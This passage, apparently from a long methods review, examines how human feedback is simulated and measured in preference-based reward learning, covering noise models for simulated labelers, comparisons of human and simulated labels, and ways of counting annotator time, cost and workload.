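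4. Reverse the answer with probability ε.

Different settings give six simulated "teachers," five of which have a single departure from the perfect one.

| Teacher | Setting | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten, on easy and hard pairs alike |
| Skip | Minimum reward | Declines to judge two poor clips |
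| Equal | Minimum difference | Calls close pairs equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

With γ = 0.9, the last 22 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 91% of the weight. Lee and colleagues changed one thing at a time to see what each flaw does, and they don't present any of the six simulated labelers as an accurate model of a person.

They tested two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE has the agent explore before getting any feedback, and rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose labels are correct, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. Training on softened labels, which treat each answer as 95% certain, barely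 helped.

On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal labelers led to better results than Oracle. A labeler that never errs is therefore not necessarily the most useful, because labeling two nearly identical clips "equal" can teach more than a forced choice between them.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that a labeler like Stoc is unreliable on close pairs, while one like Mistake also gets easy pairs wrong and so produces labels that no reward function can explain. This difference matters when methods choose which pairs to have labeled. Lee and colleagues found that methods that select the pairs on which their reward model is most uncertain get more "equal" answers, which suggests that they pick closer pairs. Such a method would get more wrong labels from Stoc but not from Mistake, so the choice between β and ε could change which method looks more robust.

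### The same β on different scales

At β = 1, a labeler misjudges a pair 12% of the time if the rewards differ by 2, and 45% of the time if they differ by 0.2. Dividing every reward by ten therefore turns a fairly reliable labeler into one who is almost guessing.

Clip length has a similar effect, because the formula uses a clip's total reward. Suppose one clip is better than another by 0.04 per step. Over 50 steps, the clip length in B-Pref's walking tasks, the gap is 2 and the error rate is 12%. Over 25 steps, the length in its manipulation tasks, the gap is 1 and the error rate is 27%. Over a single step, the error rate is 49%. If one protocol compares whole clips and another compares single moments, giving both the same β makes the labeler much less accurate in the second.

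Rewards differ in scale from task to task, so Lee and colleagues tied the thresholds for Skip and Equal to the agent's average reward. But they left β at 1 for every task.

One remedy is to put the rewards on a common scale first. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which studies learning from experts of mixed reliability, standardizes the true reward before applying β. Even then, if the rewards follow a bell curve, a "reliable" expert with β = 1 picks the worse of two random items about 27% of the time.

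Another remedy is to set β from a target error rate. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tunes β until about 95% of simulated answers agree with the true reward. If rewards followed a standardized bell curve and pairs were drawn at random, that would take a β of nearly 8. An error rate is easier to understand than a β, as long as researchers also say which pairs it applies to.

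Matching error rates doesn't work when labelers answer different questions under each protocol. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's noise models from comparisons to verdicts on single clips, where a clip is good if its score exceeds a threshold. That experiment uses only the single-clip protocol, so it doesn't favor either one, but a researcher comparing the two would have to decide what to keep the same.

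Suppose good clips score 1 above the threshold and bad clips 1 below it, and the labeler compares a good clip with a bad one at β = 1. There are at least three ways to set the error rate for single clips:

| Held equal | Error on pairs | Error on single clips |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 12% | 12% |
| β | 12% | 27% |
| Clarity of the person's impressions | 12% | 20% |

The last row uses the signal detection calculation for ratings and comparisons. Holding the flip rate equal makes the labeler too good at judging single clips, for the reason given there. Holding β equal makes the labeler too poor at it, because the β for comparisons includes noise from two impressions, while judging a single clip involves only one. So of the two obvious ways to treat the protocols equally, the first favors single-clip judgments and the second favors comparisons.

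### Six kinds of feedback, one noise level

Metz and colleagues faced this problem on a larger scale. They simulated six kinds of feedback on ten tasks, with 10,000 items of each kind. They used ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, as well as *descriptions*, which give a score to a group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. In the runs without noise, the two descriptive kinds usually did best, although demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Metz and colleagues concluded that their results challenge the assumption that comparisons are superior.

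The six kinds of feedback would demand very different things from a real person. To simulate descriptions, the program sorts every recorded moment (up to 500,000) into 10,000 clusters of about 50 and reports the average true reward in each. The reward model therefore receives precise values of the true reward at 10,000 points spread over everything the robot did. A rating is only a whole number from 1 to 10 for an entire clip, and a comparison is a single choice. Descriptions may have done best simply because they contained more exact information.

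To give such a description, a person would have to look at averaged joint positions, speeds and motor commands and assign them a numerical reward. There might be no video to watch, because the average of 50 moments might not be a position the robot could take. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

The simulated demonstrator is also hard to match. For each clip, it was whichever of four trained agents earned the most reward from the same starting point.

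Real experts are less consistent than simulated ones. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used demonstrations from an expert game tester. The tester averaged −8 at Pong, a losing score, while agents trained with feedback reached 19. At Hero, the tester averaged about 71,000 and the agents about 35,000. A simulation that uses the best available agent as its demonstrator would greatly overstate the tester's skill at Pong and understate it at Hero.

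For comparisons, Metz and colleagues dropped pairs whose total rewards differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If the rewards follow a bell curve, that removes about 6% of random pairs, all of them hard to judge. A developer who uses human labelers can't do this, because it requires knowing the true reward.

Further experiments added noise, with one number setting its level for all six kinds of feedback. Metz and colleagues also call this number β, but in their paper a higher value means a noisier labeler. The approach is reasonable for ratings and comparisons, because both are derived from the same noisy version of the underlying rewards, which is close to giving one person the same impressions under both protocols. Under the method in their appendix, a noise level of 0.5 makes a simulated rater score the worst possible clip above the best about 26% of the time and a simulated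 comparer get the same pair wrong about 22% of the time.

It's much harder to see how the same noise level could describe one person giving both descriptions and demonstrations. The noise in descriptions depends on the full range of the cluster rewards, while the noise in demonstrations depends on the standard deviation of the recorded positions and actions. For 10,000 values drawn from a bell curve, the range is nearly eight standard deviations. At a noise level of 0.5, a typical description is therefore off by about two standard deviations, even though scores are kept within the range, while a demonstrated action is off by about half a standard deviation.

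The noise also leaves out the main way a demonstration goes wrong, which is that a person's slip may make the robot fall and ruin everything that follows. Metz and colleagues altered the recorded positions and actions without replaying the demonstration. Training still treated the demonstration as better than random behavior, however noisy it became. Noise had less effect on rewards learned from demonstrations in their results, but this could be because the simulated errors were so mild.

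Metz and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. In their view, the biggest is that scores came from the true reward while demonstrations came from agents that may not have been optimal. They call their noise model for demonstrations simplistic, warn that their noise model for comparisons may leave out misclicks and misunderstandings, and recommend human studies to set realistic values for each kind of feedback. Until someone does those studies, the paper's results are better evidence about which kinds of feedback reward models can learn from than about which kinds developers should ask people for.

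### When reliability decides the winner

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at high β but less informative at low β. A researcher who tests only one value could therefore report either demonstrations or comparisons as better, even if β has the same meaning under every protocol.

The β that the learning method assumes also matters, because if it is too high, a single mistake by the labeler can nearly rule out the true reward. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward, this answer has a probability of 27% if the method assumes β = 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 if it assumes β = 10.

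However, guessing low left the estimated rewards further from the true values in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. A project that needs those values, and not just an agent that behaves well, has less reason to guess low.

These simulations calibrated β using four known rewards and five answers for each. The average error in β was 0.05 to 0.06 when the simulated person followed the formula.

A fitted β can also help when the person doesn't follow the formula. In one test, the simulated demonstrator was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. The researchers measured regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behavior that the agent missed. Regret was 0.37 with the default β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the method was given the exact biases. But fitting β did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic or pessimistic about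 what would happen next, because that kind of error differs from noise and can't be described by one number.

The only evidence from real people is still the seven-person study, which used deliberately slippery controls, so other projects shouldn't reuse its fitted values. Twenty answers are also too few to measure a flip rate well, since at a true rate of 20% the standard error is about nine percentage points. Some goals are hard to calibrate because it's hard to give people someone else's idea of what makes a good essay.

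### Simulated labels against human ones

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared the usual perfect labeler with a crowd of people. A simulated two-legged robot learned to stand, walk or run from 1,000 comparisons per task. The labels came in ten rounds over the first 190,000 training steps, and training continued to 500,000 steps without new feedback. The table gives average performance, where 1 matches an agent trained directly on the true reward.

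| Task | Human labels, during feedback | Simulated, during feedback | Human labels, after last round | Simulated, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Running | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

At 190,000 steps, the simulation looked very accurate, but by the end it overstated by more than half how well the robot learned to stand from human labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people have trouble guiding the robot once every clip looks close to the goal.

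Inconsistent voters don't seem to explain this gap. Agreement among the people judging the clips rose during training, from a Fleiss' κ of about 0.1 to 0.45. They may have agreed on something that the task's reward function doesn't measure, in which case more votes wouldn't help.

At the start, human labels were better than simulated ones. After one round of feedback and 20,000 training steps, performance was 0.66 with human labels and 0.54 with simulated ones for standing, 0.87 and 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 for running. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people often called two clips equal, while the simulated labeler never did. The B-Pref result for the four-legged robot is consistent with this explanation.

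These early results also show why a mismatch with the true reward isn't a flip rate. In the first round, human and simulated labels agreed on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. A researcher who treated the disagreements as flip rates of 25% to 42% would predict that human labels do much worse than perfect ones, but the human labels did better.

Removing hard pairs didn't reliably help either. When Metcalf and colleagues trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement instead of 100 random pairs, performance fell from 0.66 to 0.55 for standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 for walking, but rose slightly for running. So it is hard to know whether dropping near-ties helped or hurt comparisons in the study by Metz and colleagues.

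The "human" label for each pair in this experiment was the majority vote of fifty people. If each voter is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. A project that pays for one vote per pair would get much noisier labels, so these results are probably close to the best that people can do on these tasks.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labelers are suitable for developing methods and testing their components. This conclusion seems too strong, because they trained only one feedback-learning method. Their experiment can't show whether people and simulated labelers would rank several methods, let alone several protocols, in the same order.

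The gap between human and simulated labelers also varies by task in other studies. On Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as perfect ones to equally efficient. On one task they did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright. These figures are rough, since they come from a single run with human labels per task, and an author labeled two of the tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that switching from simulated to human labels lowered the average score over seven datasets from 78.6 to 75.5, but lowered the score on one walking dataset from 108.1 to 90.8.

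Ibarz and colleagues found that contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of clips of Atari games. A 10% flip rate is therefore plausible for this kind of comparison, if a little pessimistic. When they added such errors to simulated labels, performance fell only slightly in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and a few wrong labels matter more.

Human labels did worse on Pong and Breakout for a different reason. The labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes learned to drop the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. A random flip rate can't reproduce this behavior, because random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate and a consistent preference for the wrong thing doesn't.

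Simulated labelers are usually also built on the assumption that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. People might instead judge how far the behavior falls short of the best possible, which researchers call regret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained some people to judge by total reward and others by regret, then had them label 50 pairs. With a reward model based on regret, labels from people trained to use regret led to near-optimal behavior more often than labels from a control group. The equivalent approach with total reward did comparatively poorly. How well people fit the formula used in a simulated labeler can therefore depend on their training.

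All of these tests checked simulated labels against human labels only for comparisons. None checked ratings, corrections or demonstrations, so a simulation could be realistic for one protocol and inaccurate for another.

### Setting a simulated labeler for each protocol

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by matching the program to people separately under each protocol. (Language models that stand in for human judges need checks of their own.) One way to do this is as follows:

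1. Write down exactly what a person would see and what they would have to answer. If nobody could answer, change the protocol. For example, a person could score a group of similar video clips, but not an averaged list of joint positions.

2. Give people a calibration task under each protocol, with a clearly stated goal. For ratings and comparisons, record errors on close and distant items separately, along with how often people answer "equal" or "can't tell." For demonstrations and corrections, record the reward people achieve, and include the failed attempts.

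3. Standardize the true reward, using clips of the same length, and adjust the program until it reproduces the human results. Comparisons will often need both β and ε. Suppose people err on 30% of pairs that are half a standard deviation apart and 5% of pairs that are three standard deviations apart. A β of 1.9 combined with an ε of 0.05 fits both figures, whereas a single flip rate can't.

4. Choose a demonstrator with human-level skill. This could be an agent from an earlier stage of training whose scores resemble those of the people in the calibration task. Add errors while it acts, so that one slip can affect everything after it.

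5. Remove any filter that depends on the true reward. The program should face near-ties and sometimes make a correction that leaves the behavior worse. It should also answer "equal" about as often as people do.

6. If there are no human data for ratings and comparisons, derive both from the same noisy impressions. No such conversion exists for demonstrations, so try a range of skill levels and don't name a winner that depends on one of them.

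7. Run a small trial with people under every protocol, and compare the trained agents with those from the simulation. Continue well past the last round of feedback, since that is when the large gap for standing appeared. If the simulation matches people for comparisons but not for demonstrations, fix the simulated demonstrator before using it to rank the two.

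## Counting human effort

Before running a trial with people, researchers have to decide how to equalize effort across protocols. They could give each protocol 1,000 labels, 50 hours or $800, and each choice can favor a different protocol. In the earlier example, six comparisons beat six ratings, but comparisons lost when the budget was the number of answers read.

### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it leaves out |
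|---|---|
| Labels | Time per label, repeated votes, discarded answers |
| Items read | Thinking, writing and rereading |
| Minutes | How tiring each minute is, and any time before the clock starts |
| Pay | Unpaid time and differences in hourly wages |
| Mental workload | Accuracy, money and the length of the job |

Of the ways to count human effort, counting labels leaves out the most. Each "human" label in the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues took fifty votes. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on ratings of how well captions fit images and another on the same number of comparisons, which they computed from average ratings. The comparison model ranked captions almost as well, which they took as a promising sign that comparisons could cut labeling costs. However, the dataset has 68,217 ratings for 15,646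 captioned images, so each comparison drew on nearly nine ratings on average and would be less noisy than one person's quick choice between two captions.

Skipped questions also cost money. If labelers skip a fifth of the questions under one protocol, the project has to pay for 125 questions to get 100 labels.

Labeler training is easy to overlook because it happens before the first real label. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, a 2026 study described below, evaluators practiced on ten items before labeling 100. A protocol that needs twice as much practice can still take little effort per label in a project with 100,000 labels, but not in one with 200.

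Equal pay doesn't guarantee equal effort either. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, both versions of a task paid the same but rating took longer, so raters earned less per hour and had more reason to rush.

Even effort measured in minutes depends on what the timing includes. If an interface plays two video clips one after the other, the labeler spends part of each comparison waiting. Playing them side by side could cut the measured time without making the judgment easier.

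### Speed, accuracy and fatigue

People usually make more mistakes when they hurry, a pattern psychologists call the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. A labeler's error rate therefore depends on how long they spend on each item, which depends on the instructions, the pay and the deadline.

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose every extra second of looking adds new evidence with independent noise. The labeler's sensitivity, d′, then grows with the square root of the time spent. For the person in the earlier examples, who picks the worse of two answers 24% of the time, the model predicts:

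| Time per comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Half the usual time | 31% |
| Usual time | 24% |
| Twice the usual time | 16% |
| 3.3 times the usual time | 10% |

A simulation that combines a 10% flip rate from careful labelers with the answer times of hurried ones would understate the time each label takes by a factor of 3.3. It therefore has to take its noise and effort estimates from the same people in the same session.

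In the model, one comparison that takes three times as long is right 89.0% of the time, while the majority of three comparisons at normal speed is right 85.5% of the time. Real accuracy levels off sooner than the model assumes, because a labeler who doesn't know a fact won't learn it by looking at the answer for longer. Once accuracy levels off, adding another person's vote helps more than giving the same labeler more time.

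Instructions can lead labelers to work faster under one protocol than another. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, studied several ways to grade English exam essays. They told examiners who compared pairs of essays that "gut reaction/instinct is fine" and that they shouldn't re-mark the essays. Traditional markers follow a detailed scheme, with a range of marks within each level of performance. If comparing pairs is faster, some of the gain may come from these instructions rather than from the comparison format.

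Rating can also be made faster. Walland and Benton designed a "levels-only" method in which examiners choose a level but not an exact mark within it. Earlier research and a group of senior examiners had indicated that choosing the exact mark is slow and difficult. A fair test of comparisons should include a fast rating method like this one.

Fatigue makes the trade-off worse over a long session. Tired labelers can slow down to stay accurate or keep up their pace and make more mistakes. Practice has the opposite effect, especially early on. The error rate from a ten-minute calibration task at the start of the day may not apply four hours later, because labelers start the day fresh but inexperienced. Fatigue can differ between protocols, because writing 50 summaries is more tiring than giving 50 thumbs-up.

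### Asking people how hard the work was

Two protocols can take the same time but tire people unequally. Researchers usually measure this with the *NASA Task Load Index* (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s that is now used far beyond aviation. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance (where a high score means poor performance).

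In the original version, people then go through all 15 pairs of scales and say which of the two contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it is chosen. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

The choice between a plain and a weighted average can matter a lot. Suppose someone gives 80 for mental demand, 70 for effort, 60 for time pressure, 30 for frustration, 20 for performance and 10 for physical demand. The plain average is 45. If the person picks those scales 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, in that order, when comparing them in pairs, the weighted average is about 63.

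People use the NASA-TLX scales differently, so protocols are best compared by having the same people try all of them. People also answer from memory and may misjudge how well they did. The scores can't be converted into money, so they don't show whether a 10-point reduction in workload is worth an extra 20 seconds per label.

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, used several measures of effort in a 2021 study of four ways to teach an AI system. Each of 144 people used all four. Half of them worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning images:

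| Type of teaching | Spacecraft | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander | Type a caption |
| Categorizing | Give a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Do the same for a caption |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two landings | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a landing | Mark the parts of the image that justify a caption |

People rated evaluating as the most mentally demanding type of feedback in both tasks. It also took the longest, and they rated it the most frustrating on a single question from the NASA-TLX.

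The researchers also measured mental load less directly, by having people press a key whenever a circle turned pink while they were teaching. Slower reactions were supposed to indicate a heavier load. On the image task, people reacted fastest while evaluating, even though they said evaluating was the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the longer questions may have given people more opportunities to respond to the circle. Self-reports and reaction times can therefore rank protocols differently, so a study that uses only one may be misleading.

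On the spacecraft task, people took longer to choose between two landings than to fly one, which challenges the common view that comparisons are quick and demonstrations slow. They had to judge two videos for a comparison but fly only once, using four controls, for a demonstration. However, Koppol and colleagues deliberately chose simple versions of each type of feedback. They also didn't measure how much an AI system could learn from the answers, and it may learn very little from a quick flight that ends in a crash.

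### Comparisons are not always quicker

Minni and colleagues also timed eight people as they rated ten captioned images from 1 to 5, chose the better match from ten pairs of captioned images, and chose the better of two captions for each of ten images. A rating took 10.16 seconds on average, and the two kinds of comparison took 9.45 and 9.52 seconds.

The paper reports in its abstract that comparisons were faster, but acknowledges in its results section that the advantage wasn't significant. Five of the eight people were faster at comparing captioned images than at rating them, and four were faster at comparing two captions for one image. Most of the difference comes from one slow rater, who took 18 seconds per rating. Without that person, the averages are 9.03 seconds for ratings and 8.86 and 9.11 seconds for the two kinds of comparison. If the true advantage were 0.7 seconds, a study would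 need about 110 people to detect it reliably.

The pairs of captioned images were also easy to compare. The two items in a pair differed by an average of 2.57 points on the five-point scale, so people could often answer quickly. Closer pairs would probably have taken longer.

Minni and colleagues point out that a comparison requires about twice as much reading, which offsets any time saved in making the decision. They cite a study of art in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Paintings take little time to look at but can be hard to score, so comparisons may save more time for them. For long chatbot answers, where reading takes most of the time, the advantage could disappear or reverse.

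Even quick comparisons can take a lot of effort if a protocol needs many of them. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, asked 600 crowd workers to judge ten famous paintings in three ways. Workers rated each painting from one to five stars, gave each a positive whole number of any size (*magnitude estimation*), and compared every possible pair. Ten paintings make 45 pairs, so the comparisons took 45 answers, while each of the other methods took ten.

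Magnitudes took the longest per answer, but comparisons took the longest overall. Workers complained that giving magnitudes meant remembering all their earlier numbers. They then saw the three rankings their answers had produced, without being told which was which, and said how well each matched their taste. Excluding ties, 243 preferred the ranking from comparisons, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from magnitudes.

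The workers' preference is clear, but it doesn't show that a comparison is a better use of time than a star rating. As in the study of painting experts, comparisons collected more judgments than star ratings did, nine per painting instead of one. A fairer test would have workers spend the same total time on each method, perhaps by giving each painting several star ratings.

Checco and Demartini suggest that choosing pairs adaptively could make the total times similar. If nobody makes mistakes, 22 well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort ten items. That would roughly halve the work, but each mistake would matter more because fewer other comparisons could correct it.

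The study controlled well for the order of the methods by having a different group of 100 workers complete each of the six possible orders. Workers tended to favor the ranking from whichever method they had used last, so with only one order, this preference could have looked like an advantage of the last method.

### Paying for explanations

Some protocols also ask people to explain their choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this takes. Its 32 professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies, with "neutral" as a permitted answer, then watched a replay of their own work and explained their reasoning aloud. The table gives average seconds per item, with medians in parentheses.

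| Step | Judging harmlessness | Judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reply | 56.2 (48.0) | 57.4 (47.0) |
| Explaining the choice | 308.5 (280.6) | 275.3 (209.8) |

An explanation took about five times as long as a choice. The exact ratio is uncertain because the researchers removed pauses of more than 30 seconds from the choice times but didn't report doing so for the explanations. Averages are the right figures for a budget because the total includes slow items, while medians better describe a typical item.

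The explanations were meant to help a language model predict what a particular person would choose. Given only examples of a person's choices, the model correctly predicted that person's answer 48.9% of the time for harmlessness and 50.1% for helpfulness. Adding explanations raised these rates to 50.5% and 53.7%.

This test compared equal numbers of examples with and without explanations, even though an example with an explanation took about six times as much human time. Averaged over all the kinds of data in the study, going from one example to four improved accuracy by 5.6 points for harmlessness and 2.8 for helpfulness. Going from four to eight added almost nothing. For a project with one example per person, collecting a few more choices without explanations is therefore probably a better use of time than collecting explanations, at least for harmlessness. Explanations make more sense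 once extra choices no longer improve accuracy.

Asking about the features of each option is another way to get more from a comparison. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with a game in which people judged mushrooms by six features, such as color and smell. One group only chose the better mushroom in each pair. A second group also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and a third did both and described in words which features mattered. Reward models trained on the third group's answers became accurate after fewer pairs.

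Someone who compares two mushrooms and then their six features gives seven answers, so counting pairs misses most of the extra work. Peng and colleagues therefore recorded the total time people spent. The second group took significantly longer than the first (p = 0.03), but the third did not (p = 0.41). They concluded that the richest questions don't significantly increase effort.

This conclusion is weak. The third group did everything the second did and more, so it is hard to see why its task would take less time. Each group had only 12 people, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least about one standard deviation. If people's times typically vary by 40%, it would often miss a 30% increase.

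### What a demonstration has to be worth

The time ratio matters even more when one protocol asks people to produce something and another asks them to judge it. Suppose a system needs n_D demonstrations or n_C comparisons to reach the same quality, and these take t_D and t_C minutes each. Comparisons require less time when:

n_C / n_D < t_D / t_C

If three comparisons teach as much as one demonstration, comparisons save time only when a demonstration takes more than three times as long.

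The ratio of time per demonstration to time per comparison depends on how the work is organized. Suppose a project trains a model to summarize book chapters. Reading a chapter takes ten minutes, writing a summary takes another ten, and comparing two summaries takes two. A demonstration therefore takes 20 minutes. If labelers make one comparison per chapter, each comparison takes 12 minutes including the reading, and the ratio is 1.7. If they make five, the reading time is spread across all five, each comparison takes four minutes, and the ratio is 5. Demonstrations are the more efficient use of labeler time in the first case, and comparisons are in the second.

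The drawback of the second arrangement is that five comparisons about one chapter probably teach the model less than five about different chapters. A researcher therefore needs to measure n_C and t_C under the same arrangement.

Comparisons also require summaries worth comparing. If the model learned to write them from 500 earlier demonstrations, people had already spent 167 hours before the first comparison. It is reasonable to leave those hours out when deciding what to collect next, but they count as part of the effort for comparisons when deciding which protocol takes less effort from the start.

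### When counting time changes the result

Schools and exam boards have debated ratings versus comparisons for years. In *comparative judgement*, examiners repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. Supporters argue that people are bad at giving absolute marks.

Benton and Gallacher tested this in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), using 150 essays from an English exam taken by 16-year-olds. They measured how well scores from each method correlated with the same students' English coursework marks and English literature results. "Adjusted" marks are corrected for differences in how markers use the scale, which takes no human time.

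| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7.0 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One mark, adjusted | 1 | 7.0 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14.0 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Comparisons of random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119.0 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

Comparisons look good next to a single mark, which is how exam boards normally grade essays, but two adjusted marks predicted the other results about as well in less time. One comparison took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, so examiners judged essays about four times as quickly as when marking. But each essay needed 13.4 judgments, which took 23.5 minutes in total, compared with 14 minutes for the two marks.

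Benton and Gallacher then asked whether seeing two essays side by side improves judgement. They took the pairs from the comparison study and looked up which essay in each pair a given marker had scored higher. These artificial comparisons gave correlations of 0.562 and 0.650, close to those from the real comparisons. For these essays, the strength of comparative judgement seems to come from collecting many opinions and combining them well.

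The time figures are less certain than they look because software timed the comparisons, but the markers estimated their own times by choosing a range on a questionnaire. Each range covered both a 14-mark question and the 40-mark essay. Benton and Gallacher estimated an average of 11 minutes for the two and assigned about 7 of these to the essay. Dividing the time in proportion to the marks, as they describe, gives 8.1 minutes, so marking the essay twice would take about 16 minutes.

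The result still holds after this correction. Two marks would take as long as the comparisons only if marking an essay took 11.7 minutes. If every marker took the longest time in the range they chose, and the one who answered "over 20" took 30 minutes, the average for the essay would still be only 11.3 minutes. The comparisons would take no longer than two marks only if the markers had underestimated their own times.

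The study also gave comparisons an advantage in expertise. The examiners who compared essays had experience with this exam paper, while the 17 markers had never marked it. But with about 125 students, the correlations are too imprecise to show small differences in quality between the two methods. The study is decent evidence that comparisons weren't worth the extra time for these essays, but it might not apply to shorter texts or faster judges.

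Benton and Gallacher also discuss a report in which comparisons of exam essays took only 23 seconds each. If those essays had been as long as the ones in Benton and Gallacher's own study, the judges would have had to read almost 3,000 words per minute. They suggest that the essays may have been much shorter, or that the judges may have seen the same ones so often that they worked from memory. Readers can check a surprisingly low time per label in a similar way, by dividing the number of words shown by the time taken.

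Counting time can erase a method's advantage without reversing the result. In *active learning*, the system chooses which items people should label, usually those it is most uncertain about. Papers often measure the benefit by the number of labels saved. But uncertain items may be longer or harder, and a method that needs 60% fewer labels saves no time if each one takes 2.5 times as long.

Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, used a model of annotation time to check whether active learning still saves time when the items it selects are harder to label. For a program that labels the part of speech of each word, active learning needed 77% fewer hours than choosing text at random to reach 96.5% accuracy on a standard collection of English text.

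The same issue arises when a reward model chooses which pairs people compare. If it picks closely matched pairs, people will probably need longer for each one, and a simulation that counts every comparison as the same amount of effort leaves out that extra time.

### Logging and pricing effort in a new study

1. Choose the main unit according to what the project is short of. For a crowdsourcing project, this is usually money, and for one that depends on doctors, it is the doctors' time. Report labels and minutes as well, so that others can convert the results.

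2. Record when each item finishes loading, when the person answers, and when they change or submit the answer. Report total time and time without long pauses, using the same rule for pauses under every protocol. Don't combine logged times for one protocol with self-reported times for another.

3. Keep a record of all the work, including practice items, skipped questions, repeated votes and rejected answers. Also record how many words or seconds of video people had to get through.

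4. Measure errors and time together. Spread items with known answers through the whole session, and compare the first hour with the last.

5. Give the same instructions about speed under every protocol. If the budget allows, test a fast and a slow version of each, and compare protocols by the time they need to reach the same accuracy.

6. Ask about workload after each protocol, and report the six NASA-TLX scores separately as well as the average. If labelers find one protocol much more tiring, run a longer session to see whether they slow down, make more mistakes or quit.

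7. Calculate the cost of a usable label:

Cost per label = w · t · v / (1 − q) + F / n

Here w is the hourly cost of a labeler, t is the average time per vote in hours, v is the number of votes per label, and q is the share of paid votes that the project discards. F is the fixed cost of training and setup for labelers, and n is the number of usable labels.

For example, He and colleagues measured about 57 seconds for a choice and 349 seconds for a choice with an explanation. The following estimates assume a wage of $16 an hour, $160 for training under either protocol, one vote per label and no discarded votes. For 1,000 labels, a plain choice costs 41 cents and an explained one $1.71, a ratio of about 4. For 10,000 labels, the training cost is spread over more labels and the ratio rises to almost 6. If each plain choice needs three votes and each explained choice only one, the ratio for 1,000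 labels falls to about 2.

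## Choosing and assigning the labelers

The estimates for plain and explained choices both used a wage of $16 an hour. A single wage makes sense when the same people could do either job, but a project might hire lawyers to write demonstrations and crowd workers to make comparisons. If the demonstrations then train a better model, the lawyers' expertise could be the reason.

### Three things called expertise

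*Subject knowledge* is what a person knows about the task, such as contract law. Demonstrating a task usually takes more subject knowledge than judging does, so assigning the experts to the demonstration protocol helps it where it is weakest.

Crowd workers can make up for some missing knowledge by voting. If each worker picks the better answer 76% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 91% of the time. But suppose a fifth of the questions depend on a fact most workers have wrong, so that each worker is right 40% of the time on those and 85% on the rest. The average is still 76%, but the majority of five is right only 84% of the time. As the number of voters grows, accuracy approaches 80%, because the majority ends up wrong on the fifth of questions that depend on that fact.

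*Practice with the protocol* is separate from subject expertise. A lawyer who has drafted contracts for years may never have scored a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7. A company's regular annotators may have made thousands of comparisons without ever writing a demonstration. Labelers can also gain practice during a study, as the painting experts did by rating every painting before they compared any.

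*Knowledge of the AI system* is an understanding of what the system can and can't do. People who compare outputs see the system's work as they label, but people who provide demonstrations may never see it, so they might show a robot a maneuver it can't copy.

Hiring lawyers for both protocols equalizes subject knowledge, but the lawyers may still have more practice with one protocol or know more about the system under one.

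### Labelers who know some topics better than others

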